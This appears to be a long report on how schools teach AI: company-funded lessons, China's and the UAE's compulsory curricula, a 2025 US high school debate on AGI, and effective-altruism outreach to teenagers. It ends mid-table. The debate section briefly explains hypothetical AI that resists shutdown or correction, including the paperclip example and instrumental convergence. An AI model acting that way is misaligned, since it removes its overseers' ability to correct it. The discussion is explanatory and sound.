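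CodeAI, the company-backed non-profit that managed the drafting of the EU and OECD framework, launched TeachAI in 2023 with partners including Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum to advise governments and schools. TeachAI's *Do our young people have the skills that matter* (2025) promoted the framework before its launch. Companies can therefore fund the people who write guidance and those who promote it without paying for any particular lesson.

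### The argument over company funding

Critics focus on the companies' interests, since a firm that sells AI to schools gains if teachers discuss how pupils should use it and assume that they will. *An Uncomfortable Union*, a newsletter article about the academy, compares its funding to a cigarette maker paying for courses on nicotine addiction. The comparison leaves out the possibility that AI can help pupils learn, but the conflict of interest is real. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) similarly objects that the union agreed its safety standard with a company that pays for its academy.

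Critics also object to how such materials divide responsibility. If most of a lesson is about checking answers and protecting passwords, pupils may come to blame harm on careless use. Saha and colleagues describe a similar problem for teachers and parents, who often have to deal with the failures of AI systems they did not choose or design. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

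A company's name can also make a lesson seem more authoritative. In the 2026 impact report, an English head of computing says it is "just really reassuring" to teach material from DeepMind and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, because it means her department is "giving the right messages". DeepMind's expertise in how AI works doesn't make it a neutral judge of how strictly governments should regulate the technology.

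The usual reply, that funders don't control the content, is more convincing for the academy than for Experience AI. Weingarten vouched for the academy's independence while proposing a tax on the companies, which a union under their control would be unlikely to do. But she was speaking about her own project, and a union can take a hard line on the companies politically while its training courses stay favorable to their products. DeepMind openly co-developed Experience AI. Its scientists and engineers worked on the materials, and one of its directors says the company is particularly proud that the materials feature its research and role models.

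Supporters can also point out that the materials are free, so a school can use the apple and tomato lesson and add its own lesson on regulation. Sharing that addition would be harder, because the charity's licence for the safety guide lets anyone copy it for non-commercial purposes but not distribute an altered version.

The strongest argument for company funding is that the realistic alternative may be no lesson. Public money paid for the DAILy classroom study, but not for DAILy in every school. Without company grants, many of the 30,000 educators in the Experience AI network might have had no training. This is a good reason to accept the money, but not to let the donor help write the lessons. The review by Saha and colleagues includes a proposal for platforms to fund youth safety work that an independent body governs, so that the platforms don't control the work they pay for. AI lessons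 could be funded in a similar way.

Some critics would rather governments acted first. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) reports that Fairplay, a child-advocacy group, praised the unions' agreement with Microsoft but condemned Congress for doing nothing. The AFT (2026) says it negotiated the agreement because there were no meaningful federal or state rules for AI in schools.

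### What would show influence

Experience AI does not cover loss of control, but that is weak evidence that Google kept the topic out. DeepMind helped write Experience AI, whereas no AI company helped write AI4K12's chart or DAILy, and they omit the topic too. The companies' interests are also unclear. An AI company might want pupils to feel relaxed about its products, but some commentators think that companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful. If critics can treat any content as a sign of company influence, their claim is untestable, so they need to say in advance what they expect company-funded lessons to contain.

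The materials seem to differ slightly on regulation. AI4K12's older students evaluate proposed AI rules, and DAILy pupils study a White House list of rights, while the Experience AI safety sessions go no further than what pupils should expect from developers. But three sessions for 11- to 14-year-olds have less room for the topic than a full course or a chart that runs to the end of high school.

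Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of company-funded and independent AI lessons, though it would not be very hard to do. The charity's research centre has already sorted over 500 AI teaching resources by whether they cover social and ethical issues, applications, models or the workings of AI. Researchers could take a similar collection, hide the funders' names, and record who, according to each lesson, should prevent harm and whether the lesson discusses real companies or laws.

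A fair comparison of company-funded and independent lessons would have to match them by pupils' age. Suppose one in ten lessons for younger pupils and seven in ten for older pupils mention regulation, whoever funds them. A sample of 30 company-funded lessons, 20 of them for younger pupils, would include nine that mention it (30%). A sample of 30 independent lessons, ten of them for younger pupils, would include 15 (50%). The gap would look like company influence but would come entirely from the pupils' ages.

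In *Distilling the Curriculum* (2022), public health researchers van Schalkwyk and colleagues analysed school alcohol programmes funded by the drinks industry. They found that the programmes stressed young people's personal responsibility and served the industry's interests. This makes the critics' suspicion about AI lessons reasonable, but AI companies may behave differently.

The Experience AI website includes resources that DeepMind co-developed and others that the Raspberry Pi Foundation made without it, so comparing them could help show whether DeepMind influenced the content. If the foundation's own lessons for the same age group discussed company conduct and regulation much more, DeepMind's involvement would be a likely explanation. If the lessons were similar, DeepMind could still have had some influence, since a charity may avoid annoying a major donor even when the donor has no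 part in the writing. Early drafts, funders' comments and grant contracts could help settle the question.

Researchers could test whether company funding affects what pupils learn by randomly assigning classes to a company-funded or an independent lesson on privacy, then describing a data leak and asking pupils who should have prevented it. If pupils who took the company-funded lesson blamed users more often and companies less, critics would have evidence that the lessons shift responsibility. If both groups answered alike, a few sponsored lessons would probably matter less than critics fear.

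## Compulsory AI lessons in China and the United Arab Emirates

China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) require schools to teach AI, whereas the EU and OECD framework is voluntary. Both governments want the lessons to produce talent for a national AI industry, and both curricula include ethics. In China, pupils learn about dangers such as cheating, false information, loss of privacy and dependence on AI, and older pupils also study AI's role in national security.

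### From a national target to local timetables

Schools in China taught AI before the current policy. Song, Yu and colleagues wrote in *Develop AI Teaching and Learning Resources for Compulsory Education in China* that pupils in compulsory education (the first nine grades) had to take an AI course, but that not every school and teacher was ready. In its 2024 notice *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, the Chinese Ministry of Education told local education departments to make AI lessons nearly universal by 2030.

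In May 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Education followed the notice with two guides, one on what to teach about AI and the other on using generative AI in schools. The latest national change is the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry and four other government bodies issued in April 2026. It calls for AI in every local curriculum, with local authorities setting the aims, content and class hours for each stage of schooling. It does not set a national minimum number of hours, so the amount of teaching still depends on where a pupil lives.

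Beijing was the first provincial-level region to make AI lessons compulsory in every grade, according to Zou's *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (2025). The rule took effect in autumn 2025 and covers over 1,400 schools and 1.83 million pupils, according to Wu's *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (2025). The table compares Beijing's minimum teaching time with those of Hangzhou, Guangdong province and the city of Guangzhou. The Hangzhou figure comes from Wu, the Guangdong figures from the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools* (2025), and the Guangzhou figures from the Guangzhou Municipal Education Bureau's plan for 2025 to 2027, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施*. Yearly totals marked "about" assume 36 teaching weeks.

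| Place | Grades | Minimum class hours | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | All | 8 a year | 8 |
| Hangzhou | All | 10 a year | 10 |
| Guangdong province | 1–4 | 6 a year | 6 |
| | 5–9 | 10 a year | 10 |
| | 10–11 | 1 every two weeks | About 18 |
| Guangzhou | 1–2 | 3 a term | 6 |
| | 3–8 | 1 every two weeks | About 18 |

A class hour is one lesson period, usually 40 or 45 minutes, so Beijing's minimum totals 16 to 18 clock hours over grades 6 to 8, a little over half the length of the DAILy course. Schools can also spread the lessons across science, technology and other subjects, which makes it harder to check that pupils get them.

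### What each stage learns

The next table combines the Australian department's summary of the teaching guide with rules from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025). The summary uses almost the same wording on values for primary and junior high pupils. This looks like a copying error, so the table leaves out the primary entry.

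| Stage | Knowledge and skills | Values and risks | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (grades 1–6) | Try out speech and image recognition; simple visual programming | – | No independent use of open-ended tools, though teachers may use them in class |
| Junior high (7–9) | Basics of machine learning; build simple AI agents | AI's strategic value; misinformation from generative AI | Some analysis of the logic of AI-generated content |
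| Senior high (10–12) | Build simple models; study AI's effects on smart cities and national security | AI sovereignty; weighing innovation against ethical risks | Exploratory projects that include how the technology works |

AI sovereignty usually means a country's ability to develop and run AI without depending on others. It adds the danger of a whole country becoming dependent on foreign technology, which the European framework does not cover. Senior high pupils learn about this as part of national technology strategy, so the lesson is about China's position as well as their own safety.

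### The risks in the Chinese guidance

The guide on generative AI warns pupils not to copy AI-generated homework, cheat in exams, let AI replace their own ideas in creative work, turn to AI before consulting good textbooks or authoritative sources, enter personal information, or infringe copyright. The Hong Kong Education Bureau, which runs a separate school system, similarly warns in a reference document for primary teachers that relying too much on AI can become "outsourced thinking".

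Chinese pupils are supposed to go to the authoritative source first, whereas pupils under the EU and OECD framework often start with an AI-generated answer and check it against other sources. Starting with the authority should protect pupils from many errors, but it gives them less practice in spotting errors and doesn't help when the authority is wrong.

The guide is more permissive about emotional support. With guidance from teachers and parents, pupils may confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over their studies and receive comfort and advice. The European framework warns about chatbots in this role, and the president of the American teachers' union wants to ban companion chatbots for under-16s. The Chinese ministry does tell parents not to neglect children's emotional needs and to prevent over-reliance on technology.

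The guide treats bias mainly as a matter for adults. It says education officials and schools should watch for training data that could marginalise minority viewpoints and for algorithms that misjudge disadvantaged groups. None of its six warnings to pupils mentions bias.

The guide also uses "controllability" in a different sense from the two meanings of control discussed earlier. Its principle of "safety and controllability" covers data security, ethical review, content supervision and risk prevention. Local authorities are expected to keep a whitelist of AI tools that schools may use. The ministry's 2026 plan adds security reviews of educational AI models to ensure that their output is "positive" and "healthy". Control here mostly means that the authorities decide which systems enter schools and what those systems may produce. A whitelist can keep a poorly tested chatbot out of a classroom,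 but approving a system doesn't ensure that people could correct it if it resisted.

### Official lessons and a textbook series

Beijing's education authorities began with 160 sets of lesson materials, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and an activity sheet. Huang and Li's *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* describes a class of fifth-graders who made faces at a camera and watched an AI program label them happy, surprised or angry. Their teacher also showed them how to use AI safely, which could mean anything from keeping an address private to asking who stores the pictures of their faces. A teacher could also ask a pupil to smile while thinking of something sad. The program would probably still label the pupil happy, because it classifies expressions and has no access to feelings.

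At the same school, senior high pupils study image recognition algorithms and try to build programs such as a face-scanning attendance system. A teacher says their programs may be used on campus. Facial recognition is also a popular topic in American and European lessons, but pupils there usually study whom it fails and who might misuse it. Building it probably teaches the Beijing pupils more about how it works, but they would need a separate discussion about whether a school should scan its pupils' faces at all.

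Other lessons combine AI with national history. Sixth-graders at one Beijing school built an AI agent that could converse as Qian Xuesen, the pioneer of China's space programme, according to Xinhua's *Beijing launches AI curriculum to empower students* (2025). The exercise could easily teach pupils about false content by having them compare the agent's answers with Qian's own writings.

Xiong's *Teaching an Entire Generation AI* describes a seven-volume textbook series from East China Normal University Press that runs from primary school to university. The first books use a self-driving car to introduce five core concepts that match AI4K12's five big ideas one for one. Pupils then hold a structured debate about who is responsible when such a car crashes.

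If the car brakes too late and hits a cyclist while its passenger is watching a film, pupils could blame the passenger for not paying attention, the manufacturer for the faulty braking, or the city for allowing the car on that road. The debate is about blame, but pupils could reach the problem of control by also asking whether a human was really in charge if the car gave the passenger two seconds' warning.

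In a more unusual exercise in the final volume, for senior high school and above, students make a deepfake to see its potential impact, then discuss privacy, algorithmic bias and misinformation. Making one shows students how little effort a convincing fake can take, which a lecture might not get across. It also teaches them a skill that some could use against a classmate, so the rules about whose face they may use are important. Researchers could compare this exercise with one in which students only examine finished fakes, to see which group is better at recognising new ones and less willing to share them.

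### The Emirati curriculum

In May 2025 the UAE government approved AI as a subject from kindergarten to grade 12 in state schools, starting that autumn. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said pupils would learn about AI's ethics, data, algorithms, applications and risks, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces introduction of AI as curriculum subject in UAE schools* (2025).

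Arabian Business lists seven areas in the curriculum. Five are about understanding AI, using it and designing projects with it, and the other two are "ethical awareness" and "policies and community engagement". "Ethical awareness" could cover almost any danger of AI, so the heading alone gives little idea of which ones pupils will discuss. "Policies" is more distinctive, since the EU and OECD framework has no activity on an AI law or regulator. The youngest children discover AI through stories and play.

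Around a quarter of the UAE's lessons are supposed to deal with AI ethics, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Launches First National AI Curriculum in Schools*. That is a large share, but the time this takes depends on the length of the course. A quarter of a course as short as Beijing's would be two class hours a year.

The same article says that more than 1,000 trained teachers will teach nearly one million pupils, or almost 1,000 pupils each. A teacher who gives 20 lessons a week to classes of 25 would reach only 500 pupils, even if each class had one AI lesson a week. The million may include pupils at private schools, which the 2025 announcement did not cover.

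The UAE Cabinet widened the policy in September 2026 by approving an AI curriculum for all schools, as Paul (2026) reports in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*. The education ministry also merged AI with technology courses for the 2026–27 school year, according to Rasheed (2026) in *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27*.

Dependence on devices has become a more visible concern. *More AI and less screen time* (Abigael and Grassi, 2026) reports that teachers use play, discussion and critical thinking to avoid relying more on screens. *Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children* (Abigael, 2026) says the emirate's schools regulator is writing guidelines on when children should start using technology. Abigael and Grassi also report a plan to train 22,000 educators, but the training covers using AI for teaching, assessment and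 lesson planning, so a teacher could complete it and still not know how to lead a discussion about AI's dangers.

### Provision and results

The results officials have announced describe what schools provide. In April 2026 Beijing's education chief said that the city's schools were teaching the full eight hours, and that teams of experts from universities, research institutes and technology companies were visiting schools to help, as Chen reports in *北京:截至2025年底,各类学校人工智能应用覆盖率达87.7%*. The 87.7% in the headline is the "coverage rate" of AI applications in schools of all kinds, which appears to mean the share of schools that use AI. The Emirati figures count pupils and teachers. None of these figures measures what pupils learned or how their beliefs and fears about AI changed.

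Two Beijing sixth-graders told Zou how much they enjoyed robotics and coding, and one felt he had a gift for AI. Both belonged to their school's programming club, so they were probably keen already, and their interviews can't show what pupils in general take away from the lessons.

Both countries introduced the lessons in ways that would suit a study of their effects. Researchers could test pupils in Chinese cities with different minimum hours, before and after the lessons began, and see whether those with more hours improved more. In the UAE, state schools started at least a year before the policy reached private ones. Private schools mostly teach the children of foreign residents, so a study would have to compare how much each group's scores changed, not just their final scores.

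China may eventually collect the data itself. In the 2024 notice, the ministry said it would explore adding AI literacy to its national monitoring of compulsory education. If the monitoring tests only technical skill, it will not show how much students fear or trust AI.

### Whether a state that wants talent frames risk differently

Both governments say openly that they want talent. The Chinese notice begins with the need for a "talent reserve", and Arabian Business quotes a statement about an Emirati digital economy "led by skilled national talent". *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (Yang, 2025) reports that Beijing will also count pupils' skill in applying AI in their overall assessments, which gives schools a reason to spend more of their eight hours on using AI than on debating it.

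A government that needs engineers might play down anything that puts pupils off. It might worry if pupils reacted like the DAILy pupils who disliked what they learned about bias.

But the Chinese rules don't seem promotional. The ministry bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own, which a company selling chatbots would have little reason to propose. It gives duties to officials, schools, parents and suppliers as well as pupils. Unlike a charity, which can only recommend that schools use safe products, a government can keep unapproved ones out.

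The American and Chinese materials differ more clearly in what pupils are expected to criticise. In AI4K12's chart, American pupils in grades 6 to 8 criticise the use of AI for surveillance. The Chinese Ministry of Education promotes AI that analyses classroom teaching and campus monitoring data in its 2026 plan, and neither the plan nor the guide on generative AI calls for pupils to consider whether such monitoring is justified. Experience AI's safety sessions have a similar gap, because pupils mostly study fictional companies. In both cases, the organisation behind the lessons leaves its own conduct out of the discussion, though individual teachers may still raise it.

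The state's influence is hard to separate from that of companies. The Chinese notice encourages schools to develop courses with AI businesses and hire part-time teachers from them. The UAE developed its curriculum with the AI companies Presight and AI71, along with two higher-education institutions, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE moves to embed AI learning across entire school system*. The American learning priorities of 2025 also include national security, so the topic is not unique to China.

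The Chinese guide on generative AI and the 2026 plan both omit loss of control. The wish for talent does not fully explain this, because university and company courses omit it too. That wish could even be a reason to teach the topic, since a country that wants to build advanced AI will need engineers who can keep it under control. A 16-year-old who can already build a simple model is well prepared to learn how a badly written scoring rule goes wrong.

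## The 2025 American school debate on artificial general intelligence

In March and April 2025, high school debaters across the US argued over the resolution "The development of Artificial General Intelligence is immoral". It was the national topic for Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format about values. The debaters did their own reading and prepared a case for each side, whereas in China and the UAE, governments decide which dangers pupils study. In City Club of Cleveland's *2025 High School Debate Championship* (2025), a recorded district final, neither debater argued that AI could wipe out humanity, though both were free to do so.

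### How the topic won the vote

The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) sets topics for school competitions. A committee of coaches and former debaters writes the options, partly from suggestions by students and coaches, and members vote. The resolution on artificial general intelligence (AGI) won 34% of 937 coaches' votes and 35% of 3,564 students' votes (Kumar, 2025, *Lincoln-Douglas 2025 March/April Topic*).

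A topic can win with such low shares only if voters have at least three options. *Lincoln-Douglas 2026 March/April Topic* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the winner a year later, on military non-intervention, got 53% of coaches' votes and 59% of students', but voters now choose between only two options. The lower figures therefore don't show that AGI was less popular, although nearly two-thirds of the students who voted had wanted to debate something else.

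Earlier debate topics had also covered AI. NSDA's *Topics* lists Lincoln-Douglas resolutions on predictive policing in 2020 and lethal autonomous weapons in 2021. In March 2025, students in Public Forum, a two-against-two format, debated generative AI in education. Unlike these topics on particular uses of AI, the AGI topic was about whether anyone should build the technology at all.

### How a round works

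Each debater names a value, such as morality or fairness, and a "value criterion" for judging which side serves it better, then gives the main arguments with evidence. The affirmative debater presents a case first and answers questions for three minutes. The negative debater then presents an opposing case, attacks the affirmative case and answers questions. The debate ends with rebuttals from the affirmative, the negative and the affirmative again.

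The choice of criterion can decide a round. Suppose both debaters accept saving lives as the criterion, and the affirmative argues that AGI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of 80 million lives. The negative replies that AGI could prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so each year of delay means six million more deaths. With these invented figures, removing the risk would justify a delay of about 13 years.

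The affirmative could add future generations who would never be born to the count, and the negative could question whether waiting would remove the risk. If the criterion were consent, the affirmative could argue without this arithmetic that nobody may impose even a small risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

Debaters have to argue the affirmative in some rounds and the negative in others, so they must prepare both sides, whatever they believe. The two Cleveland finalists had debated each other on the same topic a week earlier, with the sides reversed.

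### Which arguments debaters met

Many debaters start from a brief, a pack of arguments and quotations for both sides. The University of Utah published one for the AGI topic, and debaters could also buy others, such as those advertised in Victory Briefs' *2025 March/April Topic Previews Available Now*. The table compares the Utah brief and the Cleveland final with DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* (2026), a guide for a later debate on banning AI that far exceeds human ability.

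| Argument | Utah brief (2025) | Cleveland final (2025) | DebateUS guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Main affirmative argument | Brief mention | – |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration of power | – | Main affirmative argument | Yes |
| Misaligned goals and extinction | One passage, on the negative side | – | Main argument against |
| Moral status of machines | – | – | – |
| Medical and scientific benefit | Yes | – | Main argument in favour |

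The University of Utah gives both sides quotations about jobs from the same study of 1.4 million posts on a freelancing website. After ChatGPT came out, weekly posts for jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work. The negative can answer that employers became willing to pay 5.7% more for the automation-prone jobs that remained. Neither figure is much evidence of how AGI would affect jobs, because AGI could by definition do the remaining ones too.

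The affirmative debater in Cleveland focused on power. He argued that only the largest companies could afford to develop AGI, and that two-thirds of the world's school-age children had no internet access at home, so the benefits would go to people who were already rich. His opponent replied that companies would release the technology as open source, free for anyone to use. She added that poor countries could skip a stage of development, as Ghana and Nigeria did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines everywhere.

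The two also disagreed about the word "development". The negative argued that it meant the attempt to build AGI, and that curiosity is never immoral in itself. The affirmative answered that if people know something is bad, developing it is bad too. His argument was stronger, because a scientist who made a deadly virus out of curiosity would still be to blame for the risk.

The negative's main argument was that AGI could fight misinformation because its autonomy would let it resist the algorithms that spread false stories. The affirmative objected that AGI's makers would program it with biased data and use it for their own ends. Both sides missed a more serious problem, which is that an AGI able to resist those algorithms might also resist the people who built it. The autonomy behind the negative's main argument would then be a reason to fear losing control.

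The University of Utah's only passage on extinction appears in the negative's evidence, under a heading about AI having no malevolent motives. In it, the psychologist Paul Bloom describes an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible, which might kill everyone so that nobody could switch it off. Like the cleaning robot, the system needs no malice to do this. A negative debater who read the whole passage aloud would therefore give her opponent a strong argument.

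DebateUS applies the point to goals other than making paper clips. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. If the system were also much smarter than people, it might be able to stop them from correcting it.

An opponent could argue that engineers would correct bad goals in weaker systems first, or that a system that powerful may never exist. DebateUS mentions the second point but otherwise gives the pro-superintelligence side mostly benefits to cite. The best answer it offers on control is computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore defer to them.

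The medical case has a weakness that neither publication mentions. The University of Utah cites AI that helps doctors read scans, and both cite AI that predicts protein shapes. These are specialised systems, so an affirmative debater could argue that such benefits don't require AGI. The negative would need to show that harder problems, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, require more general intelligence.

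None of the three sources discusses whether machines could have moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake. In Cleveland, the negative cited AGI's "conscious nature" as an advantage in checking facts. The affirmative missed the opportunity to ask whether it is right to create a conscious being to moderate social media. The negative could have replied that a good life benefits whoever lives it, or withdrawn her claim about consciousness.

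The negative won. The judges did not explain their decision during the broadcast, so viewers could not tell which argument had persuaded them. A student debater who commented on the round said that judges look at who wins the dispute over the criterion and whose impacts are biggest. Because judges decide who debated better, their decision is not a verdict on whether AGI is dangerous.

### How well the brief represented the research

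Most of the quotations in the University of Utah's brief come from researchers or established news organisations, but nearly all concern AI that existed by early 2025. The brief says AGI is "also called AI", which lets debaters use stereotyped pictures from an image generator as evidence against a technology that did not yet exist. This evidence is more solid than a forecast, but it shows only what existing AI does, which is easier to establish than what AGI would do. The brief includes no technical research on whether people could control AGI.

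At least one of its quotations is also misleading. In a radio interview about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, a scholar says that Black defendants were over four times as likely to receive very severe sentences. The ProPublica investigation she was describing measured risk scores, not sentences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. That disparity is still serious, and debaters who checked the investigation could have described it accurately.

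The negative section argues that researchers must study AI before governments can regulate it. But researchers can test existing systems without building AGI. DebateUS mentions a stronger version of the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that safety research may speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then experiment on it. The affirmative could reply that such experiments may come too late if nobody can control the system.

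### Debate compared with a lesson

Oklahoma State University's *Are We Heading Towards a Future We Cannot Control?* teaches similar material through a role-play. Students learn what AGI is, when it might arrive and what benefits and risks it could bring. They then research and argue a position on regulating it, reflect on the exercise and produce an article, podcast or essay. A course can present the main arguments, including extinction, to every student, whereas competitive debaters may leave out any argument they don't expect to win with.

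A teacher can also correct mistakes. In her last speech, the Cleveland negative said that autonomous weapons had deterred most potential conflicts. She gave no evidence, and her opponent never challenged the claim.

But an opponent has a strong motive to check sources. The affirmative checked the article cited for the claim that OpenAI is open source and told the judges that it did not support the claim. He also pointed out that another of his opponent's sources, Amazon Web Services, had a commercial interest in AI. Pupils get much less practice at checking sources in Experience AI's safety sessions, which use fictional companies.

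Few students get this practice, though. The 3,564 students who voted were about one in 5,000 American high school students. That count is only a rough guide to participation, since some voters may not have debated the topic and some debaters may not have voted. Debaters are also unusually willing to spend weeks on research, and both Cleveland finalists attended private schools.

Unlike students in a summer course on AI risk, these students had signed up for debate, and many had voted for another topic. The affirmative finalist planned to become a doctor. A debate topic can therefore reach able students who would never have applied for a course on AI, though students who choose debate still aren't representative of their classmates.

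### Whether arguing a side changes minds

People who have to defend a position often come to believe it more. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this outside the laboratory with 473 debaters from 58 countries, mostly university students. They debated 19 motions across four international tournaments, where the organisers assigned sides at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare.

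The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought the passport-free Schengen area did the UK more harm than good. Just before the debates, the two sides' answers differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe what helped its case. The gap was still about 5 points after an hour of hearing the other side.

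Debaters also became more confident in their side's case. The researchers asked them how likely supporters of the motion were to win most of the other debates on it, so that the answers would not reflect confidence in their own speaking. The two sides' answers differed by about 6 points before the debate and 8 after it. But when debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion, the two sides' choices hardly differed before the debate.

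The effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Paying debaters ten times as much for accurate answers did not clearly reduce them. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but no less biased about the strength of their case.

Lincoln-Douglas debaters may react differently because they prepare for weeks and argue both sides. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias arose partly because debaters put more work into arguments for their own side. Building both cases could weaken that effect and leave students with more balanced views. It could also make them better at defending whatever they already believed. The winner in Cleveland said that researching the other side sometimes led her to points she really liked, but she didn't say whether she had changed her mind about AGI.

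Nobody seems to have published a survey of debaters' beliefs before and after the AGI topic, although researchers have measured the effect of a public talk on AI risk. If the NSDA chose another AI topic for Lincoln-Douglas debate, researchers could fairly easily survey those debaters before the topic was announced and again two months later, with Public Forum debaters from the same schools as a comparison group. They could also check whether students' views depended on which side they had argued last.

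### Later AI topics

The NSDA's Public Forum topic for September and October 2026 was whether the US government should halt the construction of very large data centres. The two Lincoln-Douglas options for January and February 2027 were subsidies for renewable energy and the morality of using AI in offensive military operations. One of two options for Big Questions, another NSDA format, was whether technology had outpaced humanity's ability to use it ethically.

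Tournaments that set their own motions have gone further. A list from PolyU, a university in Hong Kong, includes a 2026 high school motion in favour of a monopoly on generative AI. Teams at the 2026 North American university championships debated whether breaking up large technology companies would reduce existential risk from AI.

In the 2026 essay *Debaters, Look Up*, a debate coach with 35 years of experience urges students to connect AI to almost any topic. For example, a policy that prevents a recession also protects investment in AI, so an opponent could argue that it brings dangerous AI closer. Such chains of argument are easy to build but often weak. If an argument from economic policy to extinction has four steps, each with a 50% chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the chain has about a 6% chance of being right. Students could learn to link every policy to extinction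 without learning how AI might cause it.

The same coach co-founded the GlobalAI Debates, in which students from seven countries debated a ban on superintelligence in spring 2026. The resolution came from a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for such a ban. The charity is also supporting the autumn round, which has $3,500 in prize money, according to Bauschard in *GlobalAI Debates Fall Launch; New Prize Money Available*. This raises the same concern as company-funded lessons, though hearing an opponent argue against the ban gives students some protection. But schools can also enter essays or recorded speeches, and students who choose those may never have to answer an opponent.

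## Non-Trivial, Leaf and other programmes for gifted teenagers

The effective altruism movement tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of its members think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that too few talented people are working to prevent one. For over a decade they have run workshops, camps and online courses for secondary school students, hoping that some students will choose careers in AI safety or on another global problem. The organisers usually have their own view of which problems matter most, whereas school debaters have to argue both sides of whatever topic wins the vote.

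The early programmes visited ordinary schools and led very few students to change their plans. Later ones, such as Non-Trivial and Leaf, accept about one applicant in eight. Some of their alumni now work at AI safety organisations, but nobody seems to have published a study of how many would have done so without the programmes.

### Workshops in ordinary schools

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) began in 2016 as a project of the non-profit Rethink Charity. It first asked 11 university students to set up groups in high schools, but none succeeded. SHIC also looked for high school students to lead clubs, and 98 had an introductory video call with a mentor. Only 82 students at 23 schools completed the survey at the start of the course, and 21 students at seven schools completed the one at the end. Some groups probably skipped the surveys, according to *High school EA outreach* (Low et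 al., 2019), which reviews about a dozen people's attempts to teach the ideas of effective altruism in schools.

In 2018 SHIC's staff taught the workshops themselves, mostly around Vancouver. *A Q1 update and 2018 in review*, by Bullock and Low, reports that the workshops reached 2,580 participants at 40 institutions. In a typical 80-minute session, students compared three or four charities, decided which one would receive a donation, and then heard the main ideas of effective altruism. A quarter of the schools SHIC contacted booked a workshop. Surveys before and after the workshops showed small but statistically significant changes in students' knowledge, attitudes and values.

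SHIC's most important test was whether students would return for further workshops. It invited 508 of them to an advanced workshop in November. Seventeen expressed interest and five came. Only two students, both from that group, attended another in December. SHIC also emailed a survey to 388 students three months after their workshop, but only 37 started it. In early 2019, SHIC decided to suspend its work in schools.

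Bullock and Low suggest three explanations and think each is partly true: email was a poor way to reach teenagers, students were too busy, and students had been less interested than the surveys implied. Bullock later argued that SHIC had set itself an impossible test, because the real effects would appear only years later, when a former student chose a degree or decided what to do with an inheritance. That may be right, but it also means SHIC's supporters had no results to show donors.

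Counting every student who stayed in touch with SHIC as a success would overstate its effect. Of four who did, two were already interested in effective altruism when they found SHIC, and a third would probably have discovered the ideas at some point. Only the fourth, who hoped to work in global health, was unlikely to have come across them otherwise.

Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, added up the results of all the projects Low and colleagues reviewed. He found that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career who would not otherwise have done so. Another 10 to 20 had eaten less meat or started a fundraiser. One of the projects, an annual charity run in Australia, had reached 35,000 people through talks, mostly high school students. Its organisers knew of only two people whom a talk had greatly influenced, and both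 were at university. One of them, Peter McIntyre, who later founded Non-Trivial, was already giving away about 30% of his income when he met the runners.

### From whole classes to selected applicants

*Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, a 2020 essay, offers a different explanation for these failures. It argues that a few hours of talks would have had just as little effect on a random group of university students. The movement's successful student groups were at top universities, where they could choose from thousands of able people and meet them for months. The essay recommends finding similarly able teenagers and spending as much time with them.

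Two summer camps, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) and its European counterpart, ESPR, already recruited teenagers with a talent for maths and science, for example by looking at olympiad results. According to the essay, a "decent number" of alumni had gone on to work on the problems the movement considers most important, though cause is always hard to establish.

The essay also estimates how much value is lost while younger recruits grow up. If useful work loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, recruiting someone four years younger is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴). Recruiting the younger person would need to cost about a third less to be equally worthwhile, which the essay describes as plausible.

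However, several commenters pointed out that teenagers could lose interest at any point during university. If three in ten of the younger recruits did so, the value would fall from 66% to 46%, and recruiting them would have to cost less than half as much. Another commenter thought that advice for teenagers was less valuable because most have already heard that they should go to a good university and keep their options open, whereas advice to an adult choosing a cause may be both new and important.

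Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, agreed with the essay that unselective programmes were a poor guide to selective ones. In 2021 it invited proposals for programmes for gifted people aged 15 to 25. Its stated aim was to get more talented people working on the long-term future, including AI alignment and preventing engineered pandemics. In the first year it received 93 applications and gave out more than $5 million, though not all of it for work with teenagers.

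### How each programme presents AI risk

| Programme | Students | Where AI risk comes in |
|---|---|---|
| SHIC | School classes and clubs | Existential risk was one topic among several, including poverty, animal welfare and climate change |
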